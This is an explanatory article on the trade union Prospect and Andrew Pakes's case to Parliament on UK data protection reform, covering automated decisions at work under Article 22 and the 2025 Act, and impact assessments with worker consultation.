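# Andrew Pakes and Prospect on UK AI regulation and data protection reform

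## Prospect, Andrew Pakes and the two government proposals of 2023

In March 2023 the British government put forward two proposals that affected how employers may use software to manage people. The Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (the data bill) would have loosened the rules on how organisations may use personal information. A white paper on artificial intelligence set out government policy but did not itself change the law. Prospect, a trade union for scientific, technical and professional workers, opposed both as drafted. Andrew Pakes, then one of its deputy general secretaries, made most of the union's case in public, including before the House of Commons committee that examined the bill.

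### The union and its spokesman

By its own count, Prospect has more than 160,000 members and negotiates with over 300 employers, in fields including defence, energy, telecoms, broadcasting and heritage. Prospect told Parliament in written evidence that most of its members work in the private sector. A fair number of members build or operate AI. *Digital technology* (2021), Prospect's guide for its workplace representatives, gives examples: specialists who develop AI at the National Physical Laboratory, Met Office staff who use it to forecast the weather, and National Grid engineers who use machine learning to spot faults in drone pictures.

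Pakes gave evidence on the bill on 10 May 2023. In the official transcript, Hansard's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023), he introduces himself as a deputy general secretary and the union's research lead, while the witness list describes him as director of communications and research. He also represented trade unions on the AI expert panel of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body of mostly rich countries. According to his OECD profile, *Andrew Pakes*, he was also a member of the AI working group of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions.

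He has since changed jobs, and his official UK Parliament page, *Andrew Pakes*, lists him as the Labour and Co-operative MP for Peterborough since 4 July 2024, with a majority of 118 votes. He beat the Conservative Paul Bristow, who had sat on the committee that took his evidence. Prospect's statements after the election are therefore the union's, under its general secretary Mike Clancy, and not Pakes's. Pakes does not speak for Prospect in the Commons, and the union describes itself as independent of any political party.

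### In favour of technology, on terms

Pakes told the committee that the union's approach was to "embrace technology", and he quoted a saying from the Swedish union movement that workers should fear the old machines, not the new ones. There is some evidence that Prospect meant this, although union witnesses often say such things before raising objections.

The best of that evidence is an example Pakes gave the MPs about GPS tracking. Prospect represents people who work alone and outdoors, sometimes in dangerous places. If one of them stops answering the radio, everybody has an interest in knowing where that person is, so the union has agreed to tracking for that purpose. In the same negotiations, it has often objected to managers using the location data in performance reviews. Pakes argued that using the same device to collect the same data can be acceptable for one purpose but not another.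 Other unions had made similar agreements. Pakes's February 2020 article *Why Big Data is becoming the front line* cited one at the Environment Agency that put a "privacy switch" in tracked vehicles, for use when the driver was off duty.

The union disliked technology introduced without any such bargain. Prospect recorded more complaints of this sort during the pandemic, and its 2021 guide describes several. Some employers had put tracking on work phones without consulting anyone. One had brought in software that set average times for tasks and monitored how long staff spent on them, which raised concerns about who would have access to the data and whether managers would use it to judge performance. In other cases, data from productivity software had appeared in performance reviews.

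In the 2020 article Pakes also reported a survey of more than 7,000 Prospect members, in which 48% were not confident that they knew what data their employer collected about them and 34% were not confident that the employer used it appropriately. Later polling for the union, described in LabourList's *Surveillance isn't new*, found that about one in three British workers reported some form of digital monitoring. The share of home workers who said that their employer monitored them by camera rose from 5% to 13% between April and October 2021. The first survey covered only one union's members and measured trust, not misuse. The later polling counted only people who knew about the monitoring, so it probably missed some monitored workers. Together the figures support the modest claim that Pakes mostly made, that many workers did not know what their employers were doing with their data.

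Pakes asked the committee to keep at least the existing checks in the new law, and perhaps to strengthen them so that workers had a say in how technology was introduced in their workplaces. Sir John Whittingdale, the minister for data, asked whether he accepted that the bill, "if we get this right", would benefit his members through growth and jobs. Pakes agreed that this should be the goal, but said the phrase was "doing a lot of heavy lifting".

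### Why a union argued about data protection

Data protection law is an odd place to address working conditions, as Pakes acknowledged. Asked where these rules belonged, he said he would "probably say an employment-type Bill", but the government had chosen to bring a data bill. A more basic reason for turning to data protection was that employment law had little to offer.

Prospect's concern was algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or evaluate work, whether or not a manager takes the final decision. Two labour lawyers, Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, went through the British law that applied to it. By default, they found, workers have no say over the systems an employer adopts, and employees have to obey reasonable and lawful instructions. Parliament has cut into that default in several places, each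 time narrowly:

- A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure (the one set out in legislation) can insist on bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Software for recruitment, evaluation or discipline mostly falls outside that list. In any case, collective bargaining set terms for only 26% of people in work.
- Health and safety law obliges employers to consult staff about new technology, but only about its effects on health and safety.
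- Equality law forbids discriminatory systems. A claimant must first produce some evidence of discrimination, and that evidence usually sits inside software the claimant cannot inspect.
- Unfair dismissal law protected employees only, and in most cases only after two years' service.

Pakes told the committee that the use of technology in performance management was "largely an unregulated area". That was too strong, since Prospect's own guide lists half a dozen bodies of law that an employer might break. The union had used one of them to win a settlement for a member in 2019, after a tribunal found that an online promotion test at the Home Office discriminated indirectly by race and age. *Regulating for the Future of Work*, a University of Southampton policy brief that Atkinson co-wrote, says more exactly that Britain has no regulation targeted at these systems, only a patchwork of general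 laws that fit them badly.

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, fitted better than most. It covers personal data, which the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines in *What is personal information* (2023) as information that relates to an identified or identifiable individual. A name counts, and a staff number or a computer's network address can too. Software that manages individual workers can hardly avoid handling such data, because a record of keystrokes or van journeys is of little use to a manager who cannot tell whose it is. The law also protects people whatever their employment status, including job applicants and the self-employed, whom unfair dismissal law does not cover.

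Unions relied on three parts of data protection law. The first was the subject access request, which lets a person demand to see the data an organisation holds about them and learn how the organisation uses it. The second was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which restricted solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement, for instance when software rejects a job application and nobody looks at it. The third was the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which an organisation must write before it processes personal data in ways likely to be high risk. Prospect valued DPIAs because, on its reading of the law, employers had to consult workers or their representatives when preparing them.

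The data bill would have changed the wording of the access right so that employers could refuse a worker's request for their data, or charge for it, if the request was "vexatious or excessive". Mary Towers of the TUC, who gave evidence beside Pakes, told the committee that this left employers too much discretion. She said a worker may have good reason to ask several times, because the answer to one request often helps them decide what to ask next. Repeated requests may be the only way for a worker who suspects that an algorithm is discriminating to find out how it works.

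Data protection was still not a good substitute for employment law. Atkinson and Collins point out that its rights belong to individuals, which makes problems affecting a whole workforce hard to detect. Workers cannot get personal redress by complaining to the ICO, which admits that it lacks the money to investigate every matter people raise. Towers conceded that few employers knew of their duties on impact assessments. Prospect thought these rights weak and poorly enforced, but defended them on the ground that workers had little other protection.

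### The white paper and the data bill

Both proposals came from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, under its Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. She presented the white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Its stated aims were to make responsible innovation easier, strengthen Britain's position in AI and increase public trust in the technology. Existing regulators were to apply five broad principles, which would not at first have statutory force. In her foreword, Donelan discusses the fear of losing jobs and the hope of escaping paperwork, but does not mention software that supervises staff.

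The changes that worried Prospect took up only a few clauses in the first part of the data bill. The bill also dealt with digital identity checks, nuisance calls, cookie banners, the registration of births and deaths, and the structure of the regulator. Donelan said it would "create a new UK data rights regime tailor-made for our needs" after Brexit, cut paperwork for businesses and researchers, and add £4.7 billion to the economy over ten years.

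### From consultation to statute

The bill moved through Parliament slowly and with interruptions. The table below lists its Commons dates, from the House of Commons Library briefing *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (Woodhouse, 2023), and its Lords dates, from Westminster Brief's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2021 | The government opens a consultation, "Data: a new direction", which runs until 19 November |
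| 18 July 2022 | Ministers introduce the first version of the bill |
| 5 September 2022 | Ministers call off its second reading (the first full debate) after Liz Truss wins the Conservative leadership |
| 8 March 2023 | Ministers withdraw the first version and introduce the second, much of it identical |
| 17 April 2023 | The Commons holds the second reading debate |
| 10 May 2023 | Pakes and Towers give evidence to the Public Bill Committee, which finishes its work on 23 May |
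| 29 November 2023 | The bill completes its Commons stages |
| 6 December 2023 | The bill enters the Lords, with second reading on 19 December |
| 20 March 2024 | The bill reaches committee stage in the Lords |
| May 2024 | Parliament dissolves for the general election and the unfinished bill lapses |
| 19 June 2025 | The Labour government's successor, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, becomes law |
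| 5 February 2026 | The Act's new rules on solely automated decisions take effect |

Prospect's objections had been raised before Pakes voiced them in committee. The UK government's *Data* (2022) summarised the 2,924 responses to the consultation, and the concerns it listed included the removal of the right to human review of automated decisions and of the requirement to carry out DPIAs. The LabourList article setting out Prospect's case in March 2022 had already warned that some people wanted to scrap human review.

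The committee hearings did not change the text in the way the unions wanted. Labour forced votes on a series of amendments to the data protection clauses and lost them all, as Woodhouse records. The bill then ran out of time in the Lords, but Labour's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took up the part on automated decisions. Section 80 of the Act replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, the same numbering as in the bill. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

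## Automated decisions about workers

Article 22 was a short rule that the UK took from EU law, and it covered only a small part of algorithmic management. The unions defended it because that part included the worst case, in which software dismisses a worker and no person checks the decision.

### What Article 22 restricted

The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that had legal or similarly significant effects. This included decisions based on profiling, which means using someone's data to evaluate them or predict what they will do. The ICO's guidance on monitoring staff, *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools*, gives dismissal and a pay cut for poor performance as likely examples of such effects.

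An organisation could make such a decision anyway in three situations:

- It needed the decision in order to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- Domestic law required or authorised the decision, and also protected the person's rights.
- The person had explicitly consented.

An organisation that relied on a contract or on consent had to let the person request human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. The Data Protection Act 2018 had separate safeguards for the legal exception, under the heading *Automated decision-making authorised by law* (2018). A stricter rule covered "special category" data, including data about health, race, religion and union membership. An organisation could base an automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and it also needed suitable protections.

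### What replaced it

The new rules, in the form that the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gave them, run to four articles.

- Article 22A has the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect or a similarly significant one, as before.
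- Article 22B keeps a ban on significant, solely automated decisions that use special category data, even in part. There are two ways round it. One is explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision. The other is a contract that makes the decision necessary, or a law that requires or authorises it, combined with a substantial public interest.
- Article 22C has the safeguards. The organisation must tell people about decisions it has taken about them, and must enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
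- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which effects are similarly significant and what the safeguards must include. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve them.

The largest change is that the three old exceptions no longer limit decisions that use ordinary personal data. An employer now needs only a lawful basis, as for any use of personal data. The UK GDPR has seven, and for automated decisions Article 22B rules out only "recognised legitimate interests", a list of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance.

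The most important basis for employers is ordinary "legitimate interests", which Article 22 did not accept as a ground for these decisions. In its report on recruitment software, the ICO says under *Lawful basis* that the 2025 Act has made it feasible to rely on this basis. An employer has to identify a legitimate purpose, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people affected. The employer does this weighing itself, at least at first.

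### One dismissal under both sets of rules

Suppose a warehouse company scores its packers from 0 to 100 for speed and accuracy. If a packer's score stays below 40 for a month, software sends them a dismissal letter that no manager has seen.

Under Article 22 the dismissal would probably have been unlawful. The decision is solely automated and ends a contract of employment, so the company would have needed one of the three exceptions. No law requires it to dismiss slow packers, and consent would be hard to rely on because an employee can hardly refuse an employer freely. The remaining exception is that the decision is necessary for the contract. The company could argue that it has to manage performance, but it would also have to show that it needs software to take the final decision, when a manager could read the scores and decide. In *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026), draft guidance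 on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO says that processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would reasonably do, and that a firm's choice to run its business in a particular way does not make it necessary.

Under the new articles, the company could try to justify an automated dismissal by claiming a legitimate interest in productivity. It would then face much the same question about necessity, followed by the balancing test. The ICO's draft accepts that an employer with a very large number of job applications may be able to justify automated shortlisting on this basis. Sacking one existing employee looks harder to justify, since the harm is greater and the employer doesn't have a large number of cases to process. But the law no longer prohibits such decisions by default, so a company that documents its reasons can make an argument that was not available before.

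The packer would have the four safeguards, and could also use the separate right to object to processing, which applies when an organisation relies on legitimate interests. None of this guarantees that the packer keeps the job. A human reviewer can look at the score and agree with it. Nor does Article 22C expressly require the company to hear the packer before the dismissal takes effect, although ministers could use their powers to set rules about timing. (Article 22 was no clearer on that.)

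A manager who clicks "approve" on every name in a weekly list is not meaningfully involved in the decisions under either regime. The ICO says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a token gesture or "rubber stamp" was not enough under Article 22, and that Parliament has now written this into the statute. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects the human to review the decision before it takes effect, understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks do not count, because decisions about some people would go through unchecked.

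A manager who did all of that would take the dismissal outside both the old and new rules. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness. If an HR manager reviews the data and then decides to issue a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement, so the employee gets none of the special safeguards.

In a last variation, the score also takes account of sick days, which are health data, so both regimes become strict. The company would need either the packer's explicit consent, which is doubtful at work, or a substantial public interest, which would be hard to show for a score based on packing speeds. Under the new rules, using any sensitive data triggers the ban. The ICO says in *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) that this includes small amounts and anything sensitive that the software infers. The 2025 Act therefore changed little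 for sensitive data, and its looser rules apply to significant decisions that software takes alone using ordinary data.

### What Pakes told the committee

Stephanie Peacock, who led for Labour on the bill, asked Pakes how the new rules on automated decisions would affect workers and whether he wanted greater protection. "Absolutely," he replied, according to Hansard. He said nearly all of Britain's major competitors, including the United States, were choosing more scrutiny of AI and automated decisions, while the bill diluted the GDPR's protections. He did not go through the clause or explain what replacing Article 22 would change, and soon moved on to impact assessments, about which he said much more.

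Chi Onwurah, another Labour member, asked Pakes whether workers could give free and informed consent to the sharing of their data, given the imbalance in an employment contract. Pakes wanted a stricter standard for consent at work. He said that giving your details to an online shop is a free choice, but agreeing to what your employer does with your data is different. The ICO takes the same view in its draft guidance, which tells employers to avoid relying on consent. This was a weakness in the old law too, since consent was one of the three exceptions to Article 22. The bill gave employers a way to make automated decisions without consent, but did not make valid consent any easier to obtain.

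In his other answer, on accountability, Pakes told the Conservative MP Damian Collins that employers should not use technology to make decisions without "humans in the loop", a phrase he called horrible. He also said that over the previous two years the union had increasingly seen people disciplined or performance-managed on the basis of data about their emails, their movements in and out of buildings, or their location. Such cases are probably more common among Prospect's members than dismissal by software. In many of them a manager made the decision, so Article 22 would not have applied and keeping it intact would have done little to help.

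The TUC made the detailed argument in its 2023 briefing for MPs on the second version of the bill. It objected that clause 11 replaced a prohibition with permission subject to safeguards. It admitted that the existing exceptions were uncertain and badly defined, but thought the answer was statutory guidance that unions would help write. It also disliked giving ministers the power to decide what counts as meaningful human involvement. It asked for a right to human review of every high-risk decision at work, with a right to deal with someone in person. This went well beyond Article 22 and would have covered the cases Pakes described.

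The TUC cited a "robo-firing" case as evidence that the existing law was worth keeping. Drivers won the case at the Amsterdam Court of Appeal using GDPR rights on automated decisions and on access to their data. This is good evidence that workers can use these rights, though the court was Dutch and applied the EU version. The briefing wrongly said that the bill would replace Article 21, the right to object, along with Article 22, when Clause 11 replaced only Article 22.

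### Were competitors choosing more scrutiny?

Pakes's claims about Europe were better supported than his claims about America. The EU had the same Article 22 as Britain and has kept it. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, written after the British change, notes that the EU has not loosened its restrictions on automated recruitment, although some member states have authorised automated decisions in particular circumstances.

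The United States had no federal equivalent of Article 22 in May 2023. The White House had published a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, which called for human alternatives to automated systems. New York City was about to start enforcing a law that required bias audits of hiring software. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pakes could fairly say that American policy was moving towards scrutiny when he spoke, but it started with much less scrutiny than Britain had, and federal policy soon reversed. He partly acknowledged the problem later in the session, when he warned that British employers would be buying software from American and Chinese markets with different standards.

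On the next panel, Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, gave the committee a better foreign comparison: Robodebt, a solely automated system Australia had used to look for discrepancies in benefit payments. By her account, it wrongly accused people of benefit fraud in more than 500,000 decisions, and the country was paying millions of dollars in compensation. She said Australians were now asking whether they should have had something like Article 22, and that this made it "a strange time" for Britain to be weakening its own.

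### The government's answers

Ministers presented the change as a clarification. Opening the second reading debate, Julia Lopez, then the minister for data, did not describe the bill as lowering protection. She said that organisations would know when they could use automated decisions responsibly, and that people would know when they could ask for a human, including when they were seeking "the job they have always wanted" (Hansard).

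Sir John Whittingdale, who had taken over by the committee stage, asked Pakes only about growth and jobs. Pakes replied by reminding the MPs of school exam results and the Post Office, two cases in which faulty automated systems had seriously harmed people. He urged that the checks and balances not be "one-sided". Mary Towers of the TUC questioned why rights and growth had to conflict. Whittingdale had said the committee would debate the workplace provisions in the coming weeks, and he had to respond on them six days later.

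Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2023) records Whittingdale's replies to Peacock, who wanted to protect "decision subjects", people affected by an automated decision that did not use their data. In one of her examples, a company trains a model on volunteers' data to predict mental health problems from social media posts, and a recruitment agency uses it to reject applicants who seem likely to take time off. Whittingdale answered that such applicants were already data subjects, with the same rights as anyone else. He was probably right about that example, because the agency has to process each applicant's posts. The ICO's draft guidance also treats applying a model to a specific person as data processing, whoever supplied the training data. His answer was weaker for her other main example, a decision about gritting or policing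 a neighbourhood, because it affects residents and visitors nobody has identified.

A second Labour amendment would have required organisations to tell people their rights when notifying them of a decision. Carol Monaghan of the Scottish National Party wanted an explicit duty to notify people of each decision. According to Parallel Parliament, she pointed out that the bill's explanatory notes said only that the safeguards might include notification "where appropriate". Whittingdale said that Article 22C already covered both points, and that people would receive whatever they needed to contest a decision as soon as practicable afterwards. Peacock pressed both of her proposals to a vote and lost. The article as enacted requires organisations to provide information about the decisions they take. It does not expressly require them to explain how to challenge one, so workers depend on the ICO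 reading it as Whittingdale did, which the ICO has done so far.

Her most ambitious amendment dealt directly with work. It listed ten "digital information principles at work". Under these, workers and their representatives would always know when an algorithmic system was in use and why, and would be consulted before and during its use if it might affect them significantly. They could also get human review and a written explanation of a decision. Employers would not use such systems for surveillance. The Institute for the Future of Work, a research body that helped to draft the amendment, reproduces the text on its page about the bill.

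The amendment would have had much less legal force than the list suggests. Ministers would have had to "have regard to" the principles when making regulations under Article 22D. Employers would have had no new duties, and the principles would never have applied if ministers made no regulations.

Whittingdale accepted that technology at work needed attention, but said it involved human rights, health and safety and employment law as well as data protection. This was close to Pakes's view that an employment bill was the better place to address it. Onwurah asked when and where that wider legislation would be introduced. Labour tabled the principles again in the Commons that November, and Baroness Jones of Whitchurch tabled them for the Lords committee stage, according to the Institute. They never became law, and they are also absent from the articles on automated decisions in the data Act Labour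 passed after winning the election.

When the bill returned to the Commons in November 2023, some MPs wanted to extend the safeguards to partly automated decisions. According to Connected by Data's account of the report stage (2023), the government replied that no change was needed because these decisions already had meaningful human involvement. That reply is correct by the bill's own definition, but it overlooks workers whose manager reads the file yet relies heavily on a score that neither the manager nor the worker can explain.

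### The 2025 Act and the regulator's guidance

Labour's Act kept the structure Labour had opposed, but improved it by limiting ministers' power to change the safeguards. The earlier bill would have let ministers vary them by regulation. Baroness Jones and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in the Lords to stop ministers from using this power to reduce protection. Under the 2025 Act ministers can add to the safeguards, fill in details or declare that a particular measure is not good enough, but they cannot amend Article 22C. They can still decide what counts as meaningful human involvement. With Parliament's approval, a future minister could therefore weaken the rules without changing the safeguards, by declaring that some light form of checking is enough human involvement for the safeguards not to apply.

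Critics of the first bill also objected to the new one. Open Rights Group told MPs in *BRIEFING Data Use and Access Bill HoC Second Reading* (2025) that it, too, would remove important protections. In *UK Data Use and Access Bill reduces safeguards say peers*, Computing called the change to automated decisions perhaps the bill's most contentious measure.

The new articles took full effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes. If the warehouse's software had dismissed the packer in January 2026, Article 22 would have applied, but a dismissal in March would have left the packer with only the newer safeguards. The ICO agrees with the unions on the direction of the change. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing it as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

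The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Its introductory page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), says that the previous version will stay available until the new one is final. As a result, the ICO's advice to employers is inconsistent. Its guidance on monitoring workers carries a notice that the 2025 Act's data protection provisions are in force, but the text below still says that employers need one of the three old exceptions. An employer who follows that guidance will be more cautious than the law now requires.

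Between March 2025 and January 2026 the ICO spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions with significant effects, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that they did not realise this. The sample is small, and hiring is only one use of these systems. Still, employers that do not know they are making automated decisions are unlikely to tell applicants that they can challenge those decisions.

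The ICO also has to produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which it would take into account when enforcing the law. In autumn 2026 it was still gathering material. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a call for evidence, meant to inform the code, on AI agents that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) included an article on what to expect from the code.

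## Impact assessments and the duty to consult workers

Impact assessments mattered more than Article 22 to most of Prospect's members, because an employer may have to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) even if a manager makes the final decision.

### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a DPIA when processing is likely to create a high risk to people's "rights and freedoms". The official text, which still carries its European title, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), lists three cases that always need one:

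- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale use of special category data or criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place

The ICO also has to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA.

The warehouse that scores its packers would need an impact assessment before it switched the system on, because the scores lead to dismissals. Having a manager review the scores and sign the letters would not remove the duty, since Article 35, unlike Article 22, does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. The company would have to describe what data it collects and how and why it uses the data. It would also have to assess whether the scoring is necessary and proportionate, which might mean asking whether team averages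 would do instead. It would then have to assess the risks to the packers, such as low scores for people whose disability slows them down, and set out its safeguards. If a high risk remained despite the safeguards, it would have to consult the ICO.

Article 35 qualifies both of the duties that unions cared about most. An employer must seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, "where appropriate" and without prejudice to commercial interests or security. It must review the processing "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes. The employer can go ahead despite objections from workers or their union, and it does not have to publish the assessment.

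### Prospect's guide for representatives

In November 2020 Prospect published *Data Protection Impact Assessments*, a guide for workplace representatives that gave Pakes's email address for questions. It told them to begin by asking which assessments the employer had already done on staff data and whom it had consulted. For a planned system, they should ask where the data would come from, what risks the employer had identified and how it would reduce them. If the employer had decided not to consult the union, they should ask why. The guide also suggested changes to press for, such as collecting less data, deleting it sooner or letting individuals opt out.

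It also gave representatives answers to some likely objections. An employer could not rely on a DPIA written by the software's manufacturer, because the employer is responsible for how it uses staff data. The union did not have to show what the risk was before asking for an assessment. Prospect thought that almost any technology for monitoring or evaluating staff would need one, and cited European regulators' guidance that employees are in a weak position to oppose what their employer does with their data.

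The guide made the law on consultation sound stronger than it was. Its main text quoted Article 35 as saying that the employer "shall seek the views" of workers or their representatives, but left out the words "where appropriate". A box on the same page included those words in its summary of the ICO's advice, which was that employers should seek and record people's views unless they have a good reason not to. That advice was useful to a union because an employer that left workers out would have to explain why, but it fell some way short of giving workers a right to be consulted.

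### What the data bill would have changed

Clause 17 of the data bill would have replaced the DPIA with an "assessment of high risk processing", and clause 18 dealt with consulting the regulator. The table lists the main changes as Stephanie Peacock and Sir John Whittingdale described them in committee, according to Parallel Parliament.

| | Existing law | The data bill |
|---|---|---|
| When an assessment is needed | Likely high risk, including three listed cases | Likely high risk, with more left to the organisation's judgement |
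| Description | Systematic account of the processing and its purposes | Summary of the purposes |
| Test | Necessity and proportionality | Necessity only |
| Risks | Assess them and set out safeguards | Assess them and say how to reduce them |
| Views of people affected | Seek them where appropriate | No duty |
| Consulting the ICO about high risks | Compulsory | Optional |

The warehouse company would still have had to consider the risks to its packers. But it would no longer have had to ask whether faster packing justified the intrusion, and it could have finished the assessment without consulting them.

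Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project told the committee that, in essence, organisations would only have to account for their purposes. This overstated the change, because organisations would still have a duty to assess and reduce risks. She was more accurate in saying that the new assessments would be less useful to people who wanted to challenge a system. Peacock made the same point, and said Sinclair's charity regarded DPIAs as a key tool in litigation because they record what an organisation did and what risks it knew about.

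### Pakes's case for keeping the DPIA

Peacock asked what the change would mean for workers, given that the Information Commissioner had told MPs that morning that the bill was unclear about what counted as high risk. Pakes replied that software that could hire, fire, promote or discipline people was plainly high risk, as was anything that affected a worker's standing or the trust between worker and employer.

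He thought the definition was in recital 39 of the GDPR, and said he would correct himself if he had picked the wrong one. (Recitals are the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the articles.) Recital 39 was the wrong one, as it is mostly about fairness and transparency. The wording he remembered, about "material or non-material" harm, is in recital 75, which Prospect's guide quotes at length. Recital 75 helps his argument because its examples include predicting someone's performance at work and analysing their location or movements. However, it covers risks of varying likelihood and severity, so an activity can be on its list without being *high* risk. Article 35 was a better authority. Automated evaluation that leads to hiring or firing falls within the first of its three cases, but the article does not extend to everything that might damage trust at work.

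Pakes also said that few British companies build their own AI, so most have to buy it. He had worked on a project that tracked more than 500 surveillance products on the world market, and he said most of them had been designed for the United States or China. A DPIA made the buyer find out what a product collected and where the data went. He feared that without that check, the bill could "open the back door" to "dodgy surveillance".

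The figure of 500 shows how much was on sale but gives little indication of how much British employers had bought. Pakes also reported that around a third of Prospect's members said they were subject to some form of digital monitoring or tracking. Mary Towers of the TUC said about 60% of workers thought their workplace monitored them in some way. Six months earlier, Pakes had told another committee that one in five British workers was subject to surveillance software. These figures come from different groups of people and probably from different questions, so they cannot show whether monitoring was growing, but they suggest that it was common.

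He also argued that one check at the time of purchase was not enough, because suppliers can add functions later. His example was Microsoft's office software, which gained a productivity score that could tell managers how busy their teams were, although Microsoft later retreated from it. Pakes said DPIAs mattered because they required "regular reviews". In fact, an employer can leave an old assessment alone if the risk has not changed. But a new function that rates staff would probably count as a change in risk, so the law would probably require a review in his example.

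Prospect's GPS agreements raised a similar problem, since an employer can find a new use for a tracker that the union accepted only for safety. Pakes imagined managers starting to complain that someone was making too few visits or driving too slowly between jobs. A DPIA that listed safety as the only purpose would help a union object. But Pakes said Prospect had dealt with the issue through negotiation, and he did not say that a DPIA had played any part.

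### Had the duty worked?

Peacock asked Towers for examples of unions using DPIA consultation successfully. Towers praised Prospect's guidance and its training for representatives, and said other unions had done similar work, but she did not name a workplace where a DPIA had changed anything. In the same answer, according to Hansard, she admitted that few employers knew of the duty. MPs therefore heard good evidence that unions wanted to use DPIAs, but very little that DPIAs had helped them. Her evidence is also awkward for the government, because a duty that most employers had never heard of cannot have been much of a burden on them.

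For *What do data rights do for workers?* (2024), Dencik, Brand and Murphy interviewed senior officials from 15 British union organisations in 2021, including Prospect and the TUC, and read six union documents on data at work. They chose the organisations partly through existing contacts and deliberately looked beyond the gig economy. They grouped what the officials said by theme. The study is therefore good evidence of what union officials thought before the data bill existed, but it did not measure what happened in workplaces.

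The officials found data rights useful, especially when the government was hostile to unions, but many said the rights worked best as part of collective bargaining. Prospect's own interviewee said collective agreements were the easiest way to resolve problems, and complained that data protection law overlooked groups of workers. Negotiation also had limits. The transport union TSSA had prevented some uses of vehicle trackers and wearable devices, but had not secured agreements on body-worn cameras. An official at the Communication Workers Union (CWU) pointed out that employers could walk away from agreements because they were not legally binding.

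Royal Mail's 2020 agreement with the CWU, for example, contained an assurance that technology would not "dehumanise" the workplace. In March 2023 a Commons committee reported that the company was using data from postal workers' handheld devices to discipline them, and that their speeds were compared on notice boards. The committee referred the matter to the Information Commissioner.

Dencik and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Halefom Abraha, who warns that consultation in impact assessments depends on the employer's goodwill, because the employer decides when it is appropriate. They contrast this with Germany and Austria, where works councils (elected bodies that represent staff) have formal rights over technology at work, including a veto. They conclude that data rights matter most where workers already have some power, and that elsewhere they can distract unions or even legitimise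 oppressive systems.

A strong union can often get an employer to consult it without Article 35. Workers with no union need the article more, but they are less likely to know about it or to have anyone who can read a DPIA for them. This is a problem for Pakes's argument, but it is a better reason to strengthen the duty than to abolish it, and a different group of MPs had just recommended strengthening it.

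### The select committee's recommendation

Pakes had given evidence in November 2022 to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) Committee's inquiry into the labour market. He said managers were using data from a productivity tool to discipline staff, and he later made a similar point to the bill committee. He told the BEIS Committee that the fault lay in "the management practice and how technology is applied". He also said that existing laws were not fit for the way technology was changing management, though six months later he defended one of them, but only as a minimum.

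A witness from Amazon gave the inquiry a clearer example when he acknowledged that the company could fire an employee who had three productivity flags on its system. Amazon later wrote to say that his answer was not fully correct. The committee accepted that the algorithms did not make the decision themselves. If so, Article 22 would not have applied, but Article 35 very probably would have.

The inquiry's report, the BEIS Committee's *Post-pandemic economic growth* (2023), came out on 21 April, four days after the data bill's second reading. It called on the government to make businesses carry out impact assessments of new workplace technology, through the data bill or by other means. Workers would have a right to be notified and consulted if the technology would put them under surveillance or significantly change their work, and the employer would have to explain it in plain English. This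 went further than Article 35 because the duty to assess would not depend on a high risk to personal data, and the right to consultation was not qualified by "where appropriate". The committee also wanted the government to consult on an enforceable code of practice on workplace surveillance.

Six of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives, so the recommendation did not come only from Labour and the unions. However, the BEIS Committee had taken no evidence on the new version of the bill, so its recommendation was not an assessment of clause 17. In *BEIS committee report*, the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), which had helped Prospect with its DPIA guide, noted that MPs had agreed with a proposal the institute had long made.

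### The government's defence, and the law now

Ministers took the opposite approach. One told the Commons that the bill would cut "pointless paperwork" by requiring record-keeping and risk assessment only for high-risk processing, according to Hansard. The law already required risk assessments only for such processing, and Sinclair told the bill committee that DPIAs were no great burden because of this limit.

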